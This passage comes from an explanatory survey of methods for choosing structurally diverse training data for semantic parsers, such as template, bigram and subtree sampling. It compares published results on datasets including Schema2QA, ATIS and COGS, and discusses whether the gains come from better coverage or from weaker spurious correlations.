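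Some compounds occur almost only as part of a larger compound, so counting both would be close to double counting. Keysers and colleagues devised a weighting to prevent this, and CMaxEnt uses it. For each occurrence of a compound, they find the larger compound around it that most often contains it across the whole dataset. The weight is one minus the share of the smaller compound's occurrences that are inside that larger compound. If a compound occurs several times in one example, its weight in that example is the highest of these weights.

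Suppose `Find(Dog)` occurs in 100 programs. In 95 of them it is inside `Filter(Black, Find(Dog))`, and in the other 5 it is directly under `Count`. Each occurrence in the usual combination with `Black` gets a weight of 0.05, while each occurrence directly under `Count` gets 0.95.

Oren and colleagues report that CMaxEnt raised compound entropy from 6.1 in a random sample to 7.1, and atom entropy from 3.9 to 4.4. They acknowledge that improving the search or the definition of a compound might help. They also tried a hybrid that draws a template uniformly at random, as in UAT, then uses the greedy step to choose among the programs with that template.

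The next table shows how many templates the parser's training data contained under each method. The counts include the templates in the 1,619 annotated examples, and each count comes from a single sample.

| Generated examples in the sample | Random | UAT | CMaxEnt | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 70 | 256 | 136 | 192 |
| 5,000 | 77 | 258 | 156 | 247 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 261 | 214 | 254 |
| 120,000 | 169 | 261 | 252 | 258 |
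| 1,000,000 | 223 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

A UAT sample of 2,000 examples contained more templates than a million random examples, which shows how unevenly the generated examples were spread over the templates. CMaxEnt samples contained fewer templates than UAT samples at every size, as expected, because CMaxEnt does not select for templates directly.

Keysers and colleagues had already used entropy to choose examples when they built CFQ. Their generator can produce an unlimited number of questions, each by applying a series of rules. They drew a random set of questions, then selected from it to make the combinations of rules as varied as possible while keeping simple and complex questions equally common. Their atoms are the rules and their compounds are combinations of rules, so they needed a record of how each question was made, whereas CMaxEnt needs only the finished program.

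### Covering every bigram

Bogin and colleagues choose training examples that cover as many small program structures as possible. They had found that parsers tend to fail on a program containing a small connected structure that is absent from the training data, unless the training data contains a similar one. Covering many structures can reduce this risk when researchers don't know which ones the test will contain.

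The simplest such structure is a bigram. Bogin and colleagues add an extra start node above the root of each tree, so that the program's outermost function also belongs to a bigram. Their procedure is short:

1. Pick at random a structure that occurs in the pool but not yet in the training set.
2. Pick at random an example that contains it, and add that example to the training set.
3. Repeat until the training set reaches the budget. Once the training set contains every structure in the pool, pick from all of them at random.

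Step 1 is equally likely to pick any missing bigram, whether it occurs in one program or in a thousand. The procedure therefore samples rare structures early, and they can use up much of a small budget.

CMaxEnt is designed to make compounds equally common in the sample, so it can still improve a sample in which one compound occurs once and another fifty times. The bigram method only checks whether a bigram has already occurred, so further occurrences don't affect its next choice.

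### The subtree algorithm

Gupta and colleagues combined these ideas in a general procedure, which they call Algorithm 1. Their main version uses subtrees, which are large enough to include combinations that a bigram misses, such as `Filter` with both its colour and its `Find`, but small enough to recur in many different programs. The algorithm works as follows:

1. List every subtree in the pool and count how common each one is. Mark them all as unsampled, and start with an empty training set.
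2. Pick the most frequent subtree that is still unsampled.
3. Pick an example that contains this subtree.
4. Add the example to the training set and mark the subtree as sampled.
5. If every subtree has now been sampled, mark them all as unsampled again.
6. Return to step 2 until the training set reaches the budget.

When the budget is small, the training set may fill up long before the algorithm reaches the end of the list of subtrees. It therefore makes sense to take the most frequent subtrees first, so that the rare ones are left out.

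Many examples may contain the subtree picked in step 2. Gupta and colleagues compare three rules for choosing among them in step 3:

- RANDEX picks any of these examples at random.
- RANDNEWT also picks at random, but only among examples whose template is not yet in the training set.
- FREQNEWT picks an example with the most frequent template that is not yet in the training set.

RANDEX varies only the subtrees. The other two rules vary the templates too, so they combine the aims of UAT and CMaxEnt, much as Oren and colleagues' hybrid does. FREQNEWT first chooses a common subtree and then a common template.

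The earlier methods are special cases of the same procedure. Template sampling uses whole templates in place of subtrees. Each program has exactly one template, so the algorithm takes one example of each template before it repeats any. UAT at α = 0 is nearly the same, but it draws independently, so it may repeat a template before it has picked them all.

The bigram method is a version of the subtree method that uses bigrams instead of subtrees, picks an unsampled bigram at random rather than the most frequent one, and applies RANDEX. In step 4, it marks every bigram in the chosen example as sampled, whereas the subtree method marks only the subtree it picked.

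| Method | What it varies | How it picks the next structure | How it picks the example | What it marks as sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sampling | Whole templates | Any unsampled template | At random | The example's template |
| Bigram sampling | Pairs of neighbouring nodes | At random among unsampled bigrams | At random | Every bigram in the example |
| Subtree sampling | Pieces of up to four nodes | The most frequent unsampled subtree | RANDEX, RANDNEWT or FREQNEWT | Only the subtree it picked |

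The difference in marking matters because one program contains many structures. `Count(Filter(Black, Find(Dog)))` contains five bigrams, excluding the extra start node, and sixteen subtrees. When the bigram method chooses this program, it crosses off all five bigrams and moves on to one the training set lacks. The subtree method crosses off only the subtree it was looking for, such as `Find`, and leaves the other fifteen on the list. Later steps may pick `Filter`, then `Filter` with `Find`, and choose a different program each time. Common subtrees therefore appear in several programs, so the parser can learn them in different contexts, but the method takes longer to reach rare subtrees.

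### A run by hand

Take a pool of six programs and a budget of three.

| | Sentence | Program | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | number of black dogs | `Count(Filter(Black, Find(Dog)))` | Filtered count |
| 2 | number of white cats | `Count(Filter(White, Find(Cat)))` | Filtered count |
| 3 | number of white mice | `Count(Filter(White, Find(Mouse)))` | Filtered count |
| 4 | number of dogs | `Count(Find(Dog))` | Plain count |
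| 5 | number of cats | `Count(Find(Cat))` | Plain count |
| 6 | is there a white dog | `Exists(Filter(White, Find(Dog)))` | Filtered existence check |

Counting along parent–child links, the pool contains 41 different subtrees. `Find` occurs in all six programs and `Count` in five. `Filter` occurs in four, and so does the two-node subtree Filter–Find. No other subtree occurs in more than three. With the FREQNEWT rule, the algorithm makes these choices:

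1. The most frequent subtree is `Find`, and every program contains it. The most frequent template is the filtered count, with three programs. The algorithm picks one of the three at random, say program 1, and marks `Find` as sampled.
2. The most frequent unsampled subtree is now `Count`. The filtered count is already in the training set, so the only new template that contains `Count` is the plain count. The algorithm picks program 4 or 5 at random, say program 5, and marks `Count`.
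3. `Filter` and Filter–Find are now tied. The tie makes no difference, because the only new template that contains either of them is the existence check. The algorithm picks program 6.

Now suppose that a random draw produces programs 1, 2 and 5.

| | Subtree sampling (1, 5, 6) | Random draw (1, 2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, out of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bigrams, out of 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Subtrees, out of 41 | 30 | 28 |
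| Colours that occur with `Dog` | Black and white | Black only |
| Functions applied to a filtered set | `Count` and `Exists` | `Count` only |

In the random sample, every dog whose colour is given is black, and every filtered set is passed to `Count`. A parser could learn to add `Black` whenever a request mentions a colour and a dog, or to treat `Count` and `Filter` as a unit. The structurally diverse sample contains a counterexample to each rule.

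This random draw is typical. Of the 20 possible draws of three programs, 13 contain two templates, 6 contain all three and 1 contains only one. Program 6, the only existence check, is in half of the draws, while the subtree method with FREQNEWT always includes it.

The difference in coverage is small and depends partly on luck. If step 2 had picked program 4 instead of program 5, the subtree method's sample would have covered 9 bigrams and 28 subtrees, the same as the random draw. The subtree sample would still have included all three templates and both colours of dog.

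In this run, the variety comes from the rule about new templates rather than from the choice of subtrees, because the three most frequent subtrees are so common that they hardly narrow the choice of program. Under RANDEX, if the algorithm never picks the same program twice, program 6 would get into the sample about 48% of the time, slightly less often than in a random draw. With a larger budget, the algorithm would move on to more specific subtrees, such as `Find` with `Cat`, and the choice of subtree would matter more.

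`Black` occurs only with `Dog` in both samples, because program 1 is the only one in the pool with a black animal. Sampling can make better use of the combinations in a pool, but it can't add new ones. If `ratingValue` and `numberOfPages` occur together in every program in the pool, they will occur together in every sample from it.

### What the method requires

A researcher must first turn each program into a tree. This is straightforward for most formal languages, since a computer has to parse a program to run it, but the raw tree may need adjusting. Bogin and colleagues had to rearrange the programs in Schema2QA, the dataset that Oren and colleagues used, because the position of `filter` did not show what it applied to. In ATIS, a variable appeared as `$0` in some programs and `$v0` in others, so they standardised the names to stop the sampler from treating identical structures as different.

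Template sampling also requires deciding how much detail to remove. CFQ has 228,149 different queries, which reduce to 123,262 patterns if names are blanked out and to 34,921 if properties are blanked out as well. Blanking out names alone leaves only about two questions per pattern, and if every program had its own template, template sampling would be the same as random sampling. But templates that are too coarse remove differences that matter. For COVR, a set of generated questions about animals in pictures, Bogin and colleagues' templates use one symbol for both "and" and "or", and another for all the animals. Template sampling on such data would not favor a sample with both "and" and "or" over one with only "and". Bigrams and subtrees depend less on this choice because they can keep the original symbols.

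The pool must also be large and varied, and its programs must already be paired with sentences. A common way to get such a pool is to write a synchronous grammar, a set of rules that build a sentence and its program together. Oren and colleagues used AutoQA, an existing toolkit of this kind, to generate 7 million pairs. The generated sentences are often clumsy. Where a person asked for books "with a rating of 5 that also have 100 pages or more", the grammar produced a question about a book that "gets the 5 mark". They therefore trained their parser first on the generated pairs, then on the 1,619 examples written by people.

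The author of a grammar can control some correlations directly. For the many yes/no questions in CFQ, Keysers and colleagues made a "yes" and a "no" version of each and kept one at random, so that a question's structure would not predict its answer. But a grammar contains only the constructions its author thought of, and its rules may exclude some combinations. Oren and colleagues leave open whether changing the generator to produce more templates would help.

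The method can save more work if the researcher applies it before people write the sentences. If every example in the pool already has a sentence and a program, choosing a subset saves only training time. But the sampler doesn't use the sentences, so a researcher could generate programs with a grammar, choose a varied subset, and only then pay people to write natural sentences for them. Workers rephrased generated sentences to build Overnight, another semantic parsing dataset, and choosing the programs carefully before that step could save money. A company with a log of user requests has sentences but no programs, so someone would have to write the programs before the sampler could compare them.

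Because the sampler ignores the sentences, it does nothing to vary their wording. For example, "Number of black dogs" and "how many of the dogs are black" have the same program, so the sampler does not favor including both. A training set can therefore cover every structure in the pool but contain only one phrasing of each.

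## How much does training on structurally diverse data help?

Structurally diverse training sets usually produced more accurate parsers than random sets of the same size when tested with the small language models of 2021 and 2022. The benefit ranged from none to needing far fewer training examples, depending on the dataset, the kind of test and the amount of random data in the comparison.

### More data without selection

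An alternative to choosing examples carefully is to generate more of them. In *\*-CFQ* (pronounced "star-CFQ"), Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) tested how much this helps. They extended CFQ, the set of computer-generated film questions, to almost 10 million questions. They trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on between 10,000 and a million of them. The network had no earlier training on text, and its size and number of training steps were the same in every run.

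They set the difficulty of each test by its compound divergence, a measure from 0 to 1 of how differently the training and test questions combine the same atoms. A divergence of 0 is an ordinary IID split. The table shows the share of test questions the network got wrong.

| Compound divergence | About 10,000 examples | About 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
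| 0.2 | 58.3% | 32.2% | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.4 | 83.8% | 60.7% | 35.8% | 22.4% |
| 0.6 | 97.9% | 86.1% | 69.9% | 43.6% |

Errors stopped falling at about 100,000 examples on the IID split but were still falling at a million on the harder splits. Even so, at a divergence of 0.6, the network still got 43.6% of the questions wrong with a hundred times as much data. The procedure that generated the data already favoured varied combinations of rules, so training on a purely random pool might have led to more errors.

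Tsarkov and colleagues also enlarged the grammar. New vocabulary expanded the range of possible questions about 26-fold and new sentence constructions only about 1.3-fold, but the constructions raised the error rate more. With both additions, errors on an IID split levelled off at roughly three times the rate for the base grammar. Tsarkov and colleagues suspect that a larger network would keep improving for longer.

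Training on 100,000 questions from the base grammar plus a much larger number from an extended grammar made the network worse at base-grammar questions than training on the 100,000 alone. Repeating the base-grammar questions until they made up half of the training data mostly prevented this.

### Five thousand chosen examples against a million random ones

Oren and colleagues tested selection on human-written requests, using their version of Schema2QA, which covers restaurants, people, hotels, books, films and music. The 1,619 annotated training examples contain only 33 templates, compared with 251 in the pool of 5.8 million synthetic examples. The compositional test has 304 human-written requests, with 20 templates that occur in neither training source. The IID test has 199 requests.

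The parser was BART-base, a pre-trained model that takes one sequence of words and produces another. Each score is the average of 15 models, five trained on each of three samples. Without synthetic data, the parser's exact-match accuracy on the compositional test was 20.1%. The next table gives its scores after training on a synthetic sample and then on the annotated examples. UAT samples templates evenly, CMaxEnt samples for a more even mix of the pieces inside programs, and the hybrid does both.

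| Synthetic examples | Random | UAT | CMaxEnt | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.8% | 27.8% | 17.0% | 21.1% |
| 5,000 | 22.2% | 41.4% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| 10,000 | 27.6% | 39.0% | 31.8% | 34.9% |
| 60,000 | 28.6% | 43.1% | 34.9% | 39.1% |
| 120,000 | 31.8% | 43.0% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 37.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Training on the 5,000 examples chosen by UAT gave a score 3.7 points higher than training on a million random ones, which Oren and colleagues describe as a 200-fold improvement in data efficiency. The multiple depends heavily on which results are compared. For example, 2,000 UAT examples did about as well as 10,000 random ones (a fivefold improvement), and 10,000 CMaxEnt examples did as well as 120,000 random ones (twelvefold).

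The 3.7-point lead is also uncertain, because scores varied by about three points from model to model. On the development set, which has 188 requests that use 19 other new templates, the paper's totals are almost level, at 36.1% for 5,000 UAT examples and 36.5% for a million random ones. But its separate figures for the six domains imply a UAT lead of several points on that set. The safer conclusion is that 5,000 well-chosen examples roughly matched a million random ones, which is still a large reduction in training data.

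UAT has an advantage in this test because it samples the same coarse templates that the researchers used to separate the training and test data. CMaxEnt lacks this advantage but still beat random sampling at every training-set size. It needed 120,000 examples to outperform a million random ones.

The gains from UAT levelled off after 5,000 examples. Oren and colleagues suggest that larger samples stop helping because their mix of templates becomes less even. The rise from 27.8% to 41.4% between 2,000 and 5,000 examples is harder to attribute to new templates, since their number grew only from 256 to 258. The parser may need several examples of each template.

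A random sample of 2,000 examples lowered the compositional score from 20.1% to 14.8% and the IID score from 81.2% to 71.5%. With the same number of examples chosen by UAT, the IID score fell only to 80.7%. At 5,000 examples, the IID scores were 83.4% for UAT, 81.1% for CMaxEnt and 78.9% for random sampling. By 120,000 examples, all the methods scored between 84.4% and 85.9% on the IID test, so the choice of examples no longer made much difference to that score.

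Oren and colleagues also tried GECA, an existing method that makes synthetic examples by recombining parts of old ones. With GECA's 1,342 new examples, the parser did slightly worse on both scores than the one trained only on annotated data.

### Which errors remained?

Oren and colleagues sorted samples of 40 predictions by hand. Structural errors, such as misplaced brackets or invalid queries, made up 30% of the parser's errors after training on 5,000 random examples and 0% after training on 5,000 UAT examples. The share of linking errors, in which the query does not match the content of the request, rose from 63% to 92%. Examples are invented names and missing steps, such as a sort or a filter. The number of linking errors rose by much less than their share because the UAT parser made fewer errors overall.

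The samples are too small to establish a steady trend. With random sampling, the structural share was 30% at 5,000 examples, 8% at 60,000 and 26% at a million. With CMaxEnt, it was 31% at 5,000 examples and 39% at 60,000.

Another test checked whether a parser still gets a request right when the name in it changes. The parser was right for every name in 15% of cases after training on 5,000 random examples, 33% after 5,000 UAT examples, and 37% after a million random examples.

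The parser trained on 5,000 UAT examples and the one trained on a million random examples succeeded on almost the same templates, about 40% of those in the development set. Selection therefore achieved a similar result with far less data, but did not enable the parser to handle a different set of structures. The templates on which both failed were not necessarily longer or more deeply nested. With 5,000 UAT examples, the parser got 53% of the film requests right but only 17% of those about music and 16% of those about people, though each domain had only a few dozen requests.

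### Bigram sampling on three datasets

Bogin and colleagues compared their bigram method with random sampling on COVR, ATIS and Schema2QA. Only ATIS has questions from people. They reserved 20% of the templates for testing in COVR and ATIS, and 70% in Schema2QA, because parsers did too well there with a smaller share. They used five splits of each dataset and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

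Bigram sampling matched or beat random sampling on almost every combination of dataset and budget. The benefit is therefore less likely to depend on one formal language or on a separate stage of training with annotated data, as in Oren and colleagues' experiment.

However, the Schema2QA results are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Bogin and colleagues replaced specific names in the questions with the properties they belong to. For example, the place name "alger lake, mi" became `workLocation`. This fixed questions that nobody could have answered from the wording alone. It also removed much of the linking problem that caused most of the errors in Oren and colleagues' experiment. As a result, the task isolates structure better but is a less realistic test of a virtual assistant.

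### Subtree sampling on five datasets

Gupta and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with five datasets of very different sizes.

| Dataset | Subject | Sentences | Examples | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | Animals in pictures | Generated | 100,000 | 29,141 |
| ATIS | Flights | From people | 5,037 | 1,149 |
| Overnight | 11 domains | Generated and from people | 4,419 | 87 |
| Schema2QA | People | Generated | 1,577,860 | 139 |
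| SM-CalFlow | Calendars and staff charts | From people | 106,072 | 21,082 |

They split each dataset in two ways, IID and compositionally by template ("template splits"), which gives ten combinations of dataset and split type. They made four splits for each combination and drew three training sets from each split for every sampling method and budget. They then trained BART-base on each training set.

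Gupta and colleagues report that structurally diverse sampling beat random sampling in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and split; the exception was the IID split of SM-CalFlow. Their subtree method matched or beat both the template and the bigram methods on every combination except the template split of Schema2QA, where template sampling did better. In some combinations, diverse sampling needed about half as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

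| Dataset and split | Diverse sampling beat random | Twofold efficiency reported | Subtrees matched or beat templates and bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVR, template | Yes | No | Yes |
| COVR, IID | Yes | No | Yes |
| ATIS, template | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ATIS, IID | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overnight, template | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overnight, IID | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schema2QA, template | Yes | Yes | No |
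| Schema2QA, IID | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SM-CalFlow, template | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SM-CalFlow, IID | No | No | Yes |

Repetition in the pool probably explains some of this pattern, because a random sample from a repetitive pool contains many examples with the same structures. Schema2QA has about 11,000 examples per template and Overnight about 50, while the other three datasets have between three and five. Schema2QA and Overnight are also the only datasets with a twofold gain on the IID split. But ATIS and SM-CalFlow also gained on template splits, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation.

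In SM-CalFlow, by contrast, more than a third of the templates occur in only one example, and Gupta and colleagues attribute diverse sampling's failure on the IID split to this imbalance. A sampler that looks for new structures can select many rare templates that seldom appear in an IID test set. The researchers had also removed one program that made up more than 12% of the original data, which eliminated some of the repetition that diverse sampling could have avoided.

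Even the second result needs qualifying. The paper's appendix mentions that subtrees performed slightly worse than templates on SM-CalFlow, but the main text does not count this as an exception. Gupta and colleagues attribute the poorer performance to faults in how they converted the programs into trees, and to free text inside the programs, which produced many meaningless subtrees.

### When the older methods lost to random sampling

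On IID splits, the original template and bigram methods often did worse than random sampling. Both ignore how common a structure is, so they over-represent rare structures.

Gupta and colleagues changed both methods to take the most frequent unsampled structures first, as subtree sampling does. This greatly improved their performance on IID splits and only slightly reduced it on template splits. Part of the subtree method's advantage over the original versions therefore comes from this ordering rather than from the size of the structures. The change did not help template sampling on COVR, where short templates dominate, because taking frequent templates first meant taking only short ones.

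To vary templates as well as subtrees, a sampler can choose only examples with new templates. This worked better on template splits than choosing any example that contained the wanted subtree, but slightly worse on IID splits. The best way to sample therefore depends on whether the parser's inputs will mostly have familiar or new structures.

Bogin et al. and Gupta et al. both used the test set to decide when to stop training, which makes their absolute scores too optimistic. They justify this by saying they were not trying to measure how good a model could be. Their comparisons between samplers are more reliable than the scores because they treated every sampler the same way, though a method with less stable training could benefit more. Oren et al. used a separate IID development set instead.

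### If the pool already has labels, why not use all of it?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that needing a pool of programs already paired with sentences is a key limitation. If people have annotated the whole pool, selecting examples from it saves only training time. That saving was small in their experiments, where each run took between a few minutes and a couple of hours on one graphics processor.

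They reply that developers who have no data yet can select sentences from a grammar's output before people or software rephrase them. Halving the number of examples could then halve the amount of rephrasing.

Oren and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this situation, because their pool came from a grammar. But they did not pay anyone to rephrase the selected sentences, and their parser still needed 1,619 examples from people. Neither they nor Gupta and colleagues measured a saving in annotation cost.

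The size of any benefit would also depend on the grammar. Of the two fully generated pools that Gupta and colleagues compared, Schema2QA showed the twofold gain on both splits, while COVR showed it on neither. For developers who have real requests but no programs, Gupta and colleagues suggest that future methods look for variety in the sentences themselves.

### Evidence from later and larger models

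Few studies have directly replicated these results on larger models. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023) found that bigger datasets and more complex patterns helped models handle new combinations, which broadly agrees with the earlier work. But it also used fairly small Transformers, and notes that very large models may behave differently.

The closest recent evidence comes from text-to-SQL, the form of semantic parsing that turns questions into SQL database commands. *LIMIT* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on a small selected set of examples and reports strong performance with a hundredth of the data that earlier work had assumed was necessary. This supports careful data selection for a model much larger than BART-base. It is weaker evidence for structural diversity in particular, because the method selects the examples with the greatest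 instructional value and the training also included a reinforcement learning stage.

Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, fine-tuned several families of language models on three large text-to-SQL benchmarks and compared the structures in the training queries with those in the target queries. Fine-tuning improved accuracy substantially when the structures matched well, but helped little or not at all when they matched poorly. A developer who knows which queries users will send may therefore do better by choosing training data with similar structures than by covering every structure in the pool, as the results on SM-CalFlow's IID split also suggest.

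## Does diversity help by weakening spurious correlations?

Gupta and colleagues give two explanations for why structurally diverse training sets produce better parsers. The first is that a diverse set covers more of the possible substructures, so fewer of those in the test set are new to the parser. The second is that substructures are less strongly correlated in a diverse set, so the parser is less likely to learn to treat two of them as a unit.

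Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different advice. If only coverage matters, a researcher can stop sampling once every substructure has appeared in the training set. If correlations matter too, the researcher also has to check how often substructures occur together and apart, because two that occur together 99 times and apart once are still strongly correlated.

### Evidence on coverage

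To compare coverage, Gupta and colleagues drew equal-sized samples from each dataset, some at random and some with the RANDEX version of subtree sampling. They ranked all the subtrees by how many programs contain them, then counted how many from each part of the ranking appeared in each sample. The diverse samples contained more distinct subtrees, especially rare ones. They did not lose common subtrees, because the algorithm takes the most frequent ones first.

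The diverse samples also contained more templates and more distinct sequences of one to three words. Although the sampler does not use the sentences, different programs tend to require different words.

This analysis confirms that the sampler does what its designers intended, but it does not show that better coverage caused the gains in accuracy. Gupta and colleagues did not report whether training sets with better coverage produced better parsers. Stronger support for the coverage explanation comes from Bogin and colleagues' earlier finding that parsers tend to fail on programs containing a small structure missing from the training data.

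### How Gupta and colleagues measured correlation

Mutual information measures how much the presence or absence of one subtree reveals about the presence or absence of another. For subtrees s and t, it is

MI(s, t) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here x is 1 if a randomly chosen program contains s and 0 otherwise, and y is defined the same way for t. The sum runs over the four combinations of x and y. The paper prints a minus sign in front of the sum, which must be a mistake, since it would make every value zero or negative.

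Suppose `ratingValue` and `numberOfPages` each occur in 100 of 1,000 programs. Their mutual information is zero if they occur independently and 0.47 bits if they always occur together, which is the highest value possible for parts this rare. Two parts that each occur in half the programs, and always together, would have 1 bit of mutual information.

Gupta and colleagues averaged this quantity over all pairs of subtrees in a sample:

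AMI = (1 / |S|²) × Σ MI(s, t), over all s and t in S

S is the set of distinct subtrees in the sample, and |S| is their number. The formula divides by |S|² to allow for the larger number of subtrees in diverse samples. It also pairs each subtree with itself. The mutual information of this pair is the subtree's entropy, which is low for very rare subtrees and highest for those that occur in half the programs.

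AMI was lower in diverse samples than in random ones. Gupta and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare AMI with parser accuracy across training sets. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and −1 would mean that a set with lower AMI always gave a more accurate parser.

| Split and training budget | COVR | Overnight | Schema2QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID, 100 examples | −0.50 | −0.83 | −0.39 |
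| IID, 300 examples | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.56 |
| Template, 100 examples | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.68 |
| Template, 300 examples | −0.60 | −0.56 | −0.64 |

All twelve correlations between AMI and accuracy are negative, as the explanation predicts. But each was computed over a mix of random training sets and sets from two versions of subtree sampling. If the diverse sets gave better parsers for any reason, any other property that distinguishes them from random sets, including coverage, would also correlate with accuracy. A stricter test would compare AMI and accuracy among random training sets only. The paper reports no correlations between AMI and accuracy for ATIS and SM-CalFlow, the two datasets with the most distinct subtrees.

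### Why a lower AMI need not mean weaker correlations

A small calculation, not from the paper, shows another problem. Each sample below has four programs, each with two parts written as letters. The calculation treats single parts as the only substructures and counts self-pairs, as the paper's formula does.

| Sample | Programs | Distinct parts | AMI | How often a part occurs with its most common partner |
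|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ab, ab, cd, cd | 4 | 1 bit | 100% |
| B | ac, ad, bc, bd | 4 | 0.5 bits | 50% |
| C | pq, rs, tu, vw | 8 | about 0.29 bits | 100% |

In sample A, knowing whether a program contains `a` is enough to work out all its other parts, so each of the 16 pairs has 1 bit of mutual information.

In sample B, knowing whether a program contains `a` or `b` gives no information about whether it contains `c` or `d`, so the eight pairs that combine the two groups have 0 bits. The four self-pairs have 1 bit each. The pairs `a` with `b` and `c` with `d` also have 1 bit in each order, because every program contains exactly one part from each pair. The average is 8/16 bits.

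In sample C, each part occurs in one program out of four and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The eight self-pairs and the eight pairs of partners each have this value. The other 48 pairs have about 0.123 bits each, because the two parts never occur together. The total is about 18.9 bits, an average of 0.29 over the 64 pairs.

Sample C has the lowest AMI, although every part occurs with only one partner. A parser trained on C would get no examples of `p` without `q`, so the correlation that matters is as strong as in sample A. Leaving out the self-pairs would not change the ranking, since the averages would then be 1, 0.33 and 0.22, in the same order.

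AMI is low in C because the sample has more parts and each part is rarer. In a training set of 300 programs, a subtree that occurs once has an entropy of about 0.03 bits, and no pair that includes it can have higher mutual information. Diverse samples contain more rare subtrees, as the coverage analysis showed, so their AMI would tend to be lower even if every rare subtree always appeared with the same other subtrees.

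AMI also includes the legitimate correlations that come from the grammar, such as the one between `Filter` and the larger subtree Filter–Find.

None of this refutes the explanation. The change from sample A to sample B is the kind of improvement that Gupta and colleagues describe, and AMI does fall with that change. But a fall in AMI alone can't show whether a diverse sample is more like B or more like C. Comparing only the subtrees that occur at similar frequencies in the random and diverse samples would be more informative.

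### Why coverage and correlation change together

If `ratingValue` always occurs with `numberOfPages`, the training set has no program with `ratingValue` alone. Adding one fills a gap in coverage and also weakens the correlation. A sampler that selects missing structures will usually do both.

A researcher could separate the two effects by keeping the same combinations and changing only how often each one occurs. The next table shows three possible training sets of 100 programs.

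| Training set | ac | ad | bc | bd | Combinations covered | Mutual information of a and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |
| Skewed | 49 | 1 | 1 | 49 | 4 of 4 | 0.86 bits |
| Incomplete | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 2 of 4 | 1 bit |

The balanced and skewed sets have the same coverage but very different correlations, while the skewed and incomplete sets differ mainly in coverage. The researcher would train a parser on each set and test all three parsers on larger programs that none of the sets contains. If the parser trained on the skewed set did about as well as the one trained on the balanced set, coverage would explain most of the benefit. If it did about as badly as the one trained on the incomplete set, the difference in correlations would explain most of the benefit. Gupta and colleagues did not run this kind of comparison.

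Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in a simpler setting in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small Transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, then tested them on new sequences of the same functions. They gradually skewed how often each function appeared in each position and how often each pair of functions appeared side by side. They skewed the training and test sets in opposite directions, so positions and pairings that were rare in training were more common in the test.

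Accuracy fell steadily as the positions became more skewed, which suggests that proportions matter as well as coverage. When the pairs were skewed instead and the functions were simple letter substitutions, accuracy held up unless the skew was so extreme that some pairs were missing from training, which suggests that coverage mattered more than proportions in that case. With more varied functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, the models were more sensitive to skewed pairs. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, because different sequences of these functions often give the same output. The models had to carry out the functions rather than write a program, so the results may not transfer to semantic parsing.

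del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, tried to separate diversity from correlation using pictures of coloured objects. A model had to name an object's shape, and the test used combinations of shape and colour that were missing from training. The researchers kept the total number of colours fixed and varied how many of them appeared on both cubes and cylinders. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.79 with the mutual information between colour and shape, scaled to account for their entropies. At similar levels of mutual information, training sets with more colours still gave better results.

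That is evidence that diversity helps by weakening spurious correlations, and that it has some further benefit that mutual information does not capture. But giving cubes and cylinders more colours in common also increases coverage by adding new combinations of shape and colour, so the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations.

Other experiments rule out the amount of data as the cause but have the same difficulty. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) kept the number of training images fixed and found that image generators benefited more from additional distinct combinations than from extra images of each combination. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that more data was not enough without more varied concepts. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), small training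 sets gave poor results on new instructions even when every instruction value appeared at least once. A set of 16 tasks that covered every pair of values could support much better results. The researchers based this set on an orthogonal design, which makes all pairs equally common, so it removes pairwise correlations at the same time as it completes the coverage of pairs.

### Type diversity

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) proposes a more specific account. It defines type diversity as the number of ways a grammar can build a phrase of a given type. "A cat" and "the mice" are noun phrases built in one way, and "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" are noun phrases built in another. Replacing "cat" with "dog" does not increase the type diversity of noun phrases. However, each verb counts as a separate way to build its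 type, so adding verbs increases the type diversity of verbs.

Their main experiment used COGS, a dataset of simple English sentences paired with logical forms. In its training set, phrases such as "on the plate" modify objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but never subjects. One test uses such phrases to modify subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Small Transformers had failed this test completely, though they often handled familiar words in new positions well. Earlier researchers had concluded that new structures are harder for Transformers than new uses of words.

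Wu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that part of the problem was superficial. Because subjects in the training data are always short, the numbers and the order of terms in the logical form follow patterns that don't hold in the test. They added participial phrases to the training data, as in "a man painting the spaceship", and accuracy rose. Moisio and colleagues repeated this experiment and added versions in which the new phrases occurred only in subjects.

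| Training data | Accuracy on the test with modified subjects |
|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0% |
| Participial phrases in subjects and objects | 32.0% |
| Participial phrases in subjects only | 0.2% |
| In subjects and objects, with the same logical form as prepositional phrases | 83.8% |
| In subjects only, with the same logical form as prepositional phrases | 81.8% |

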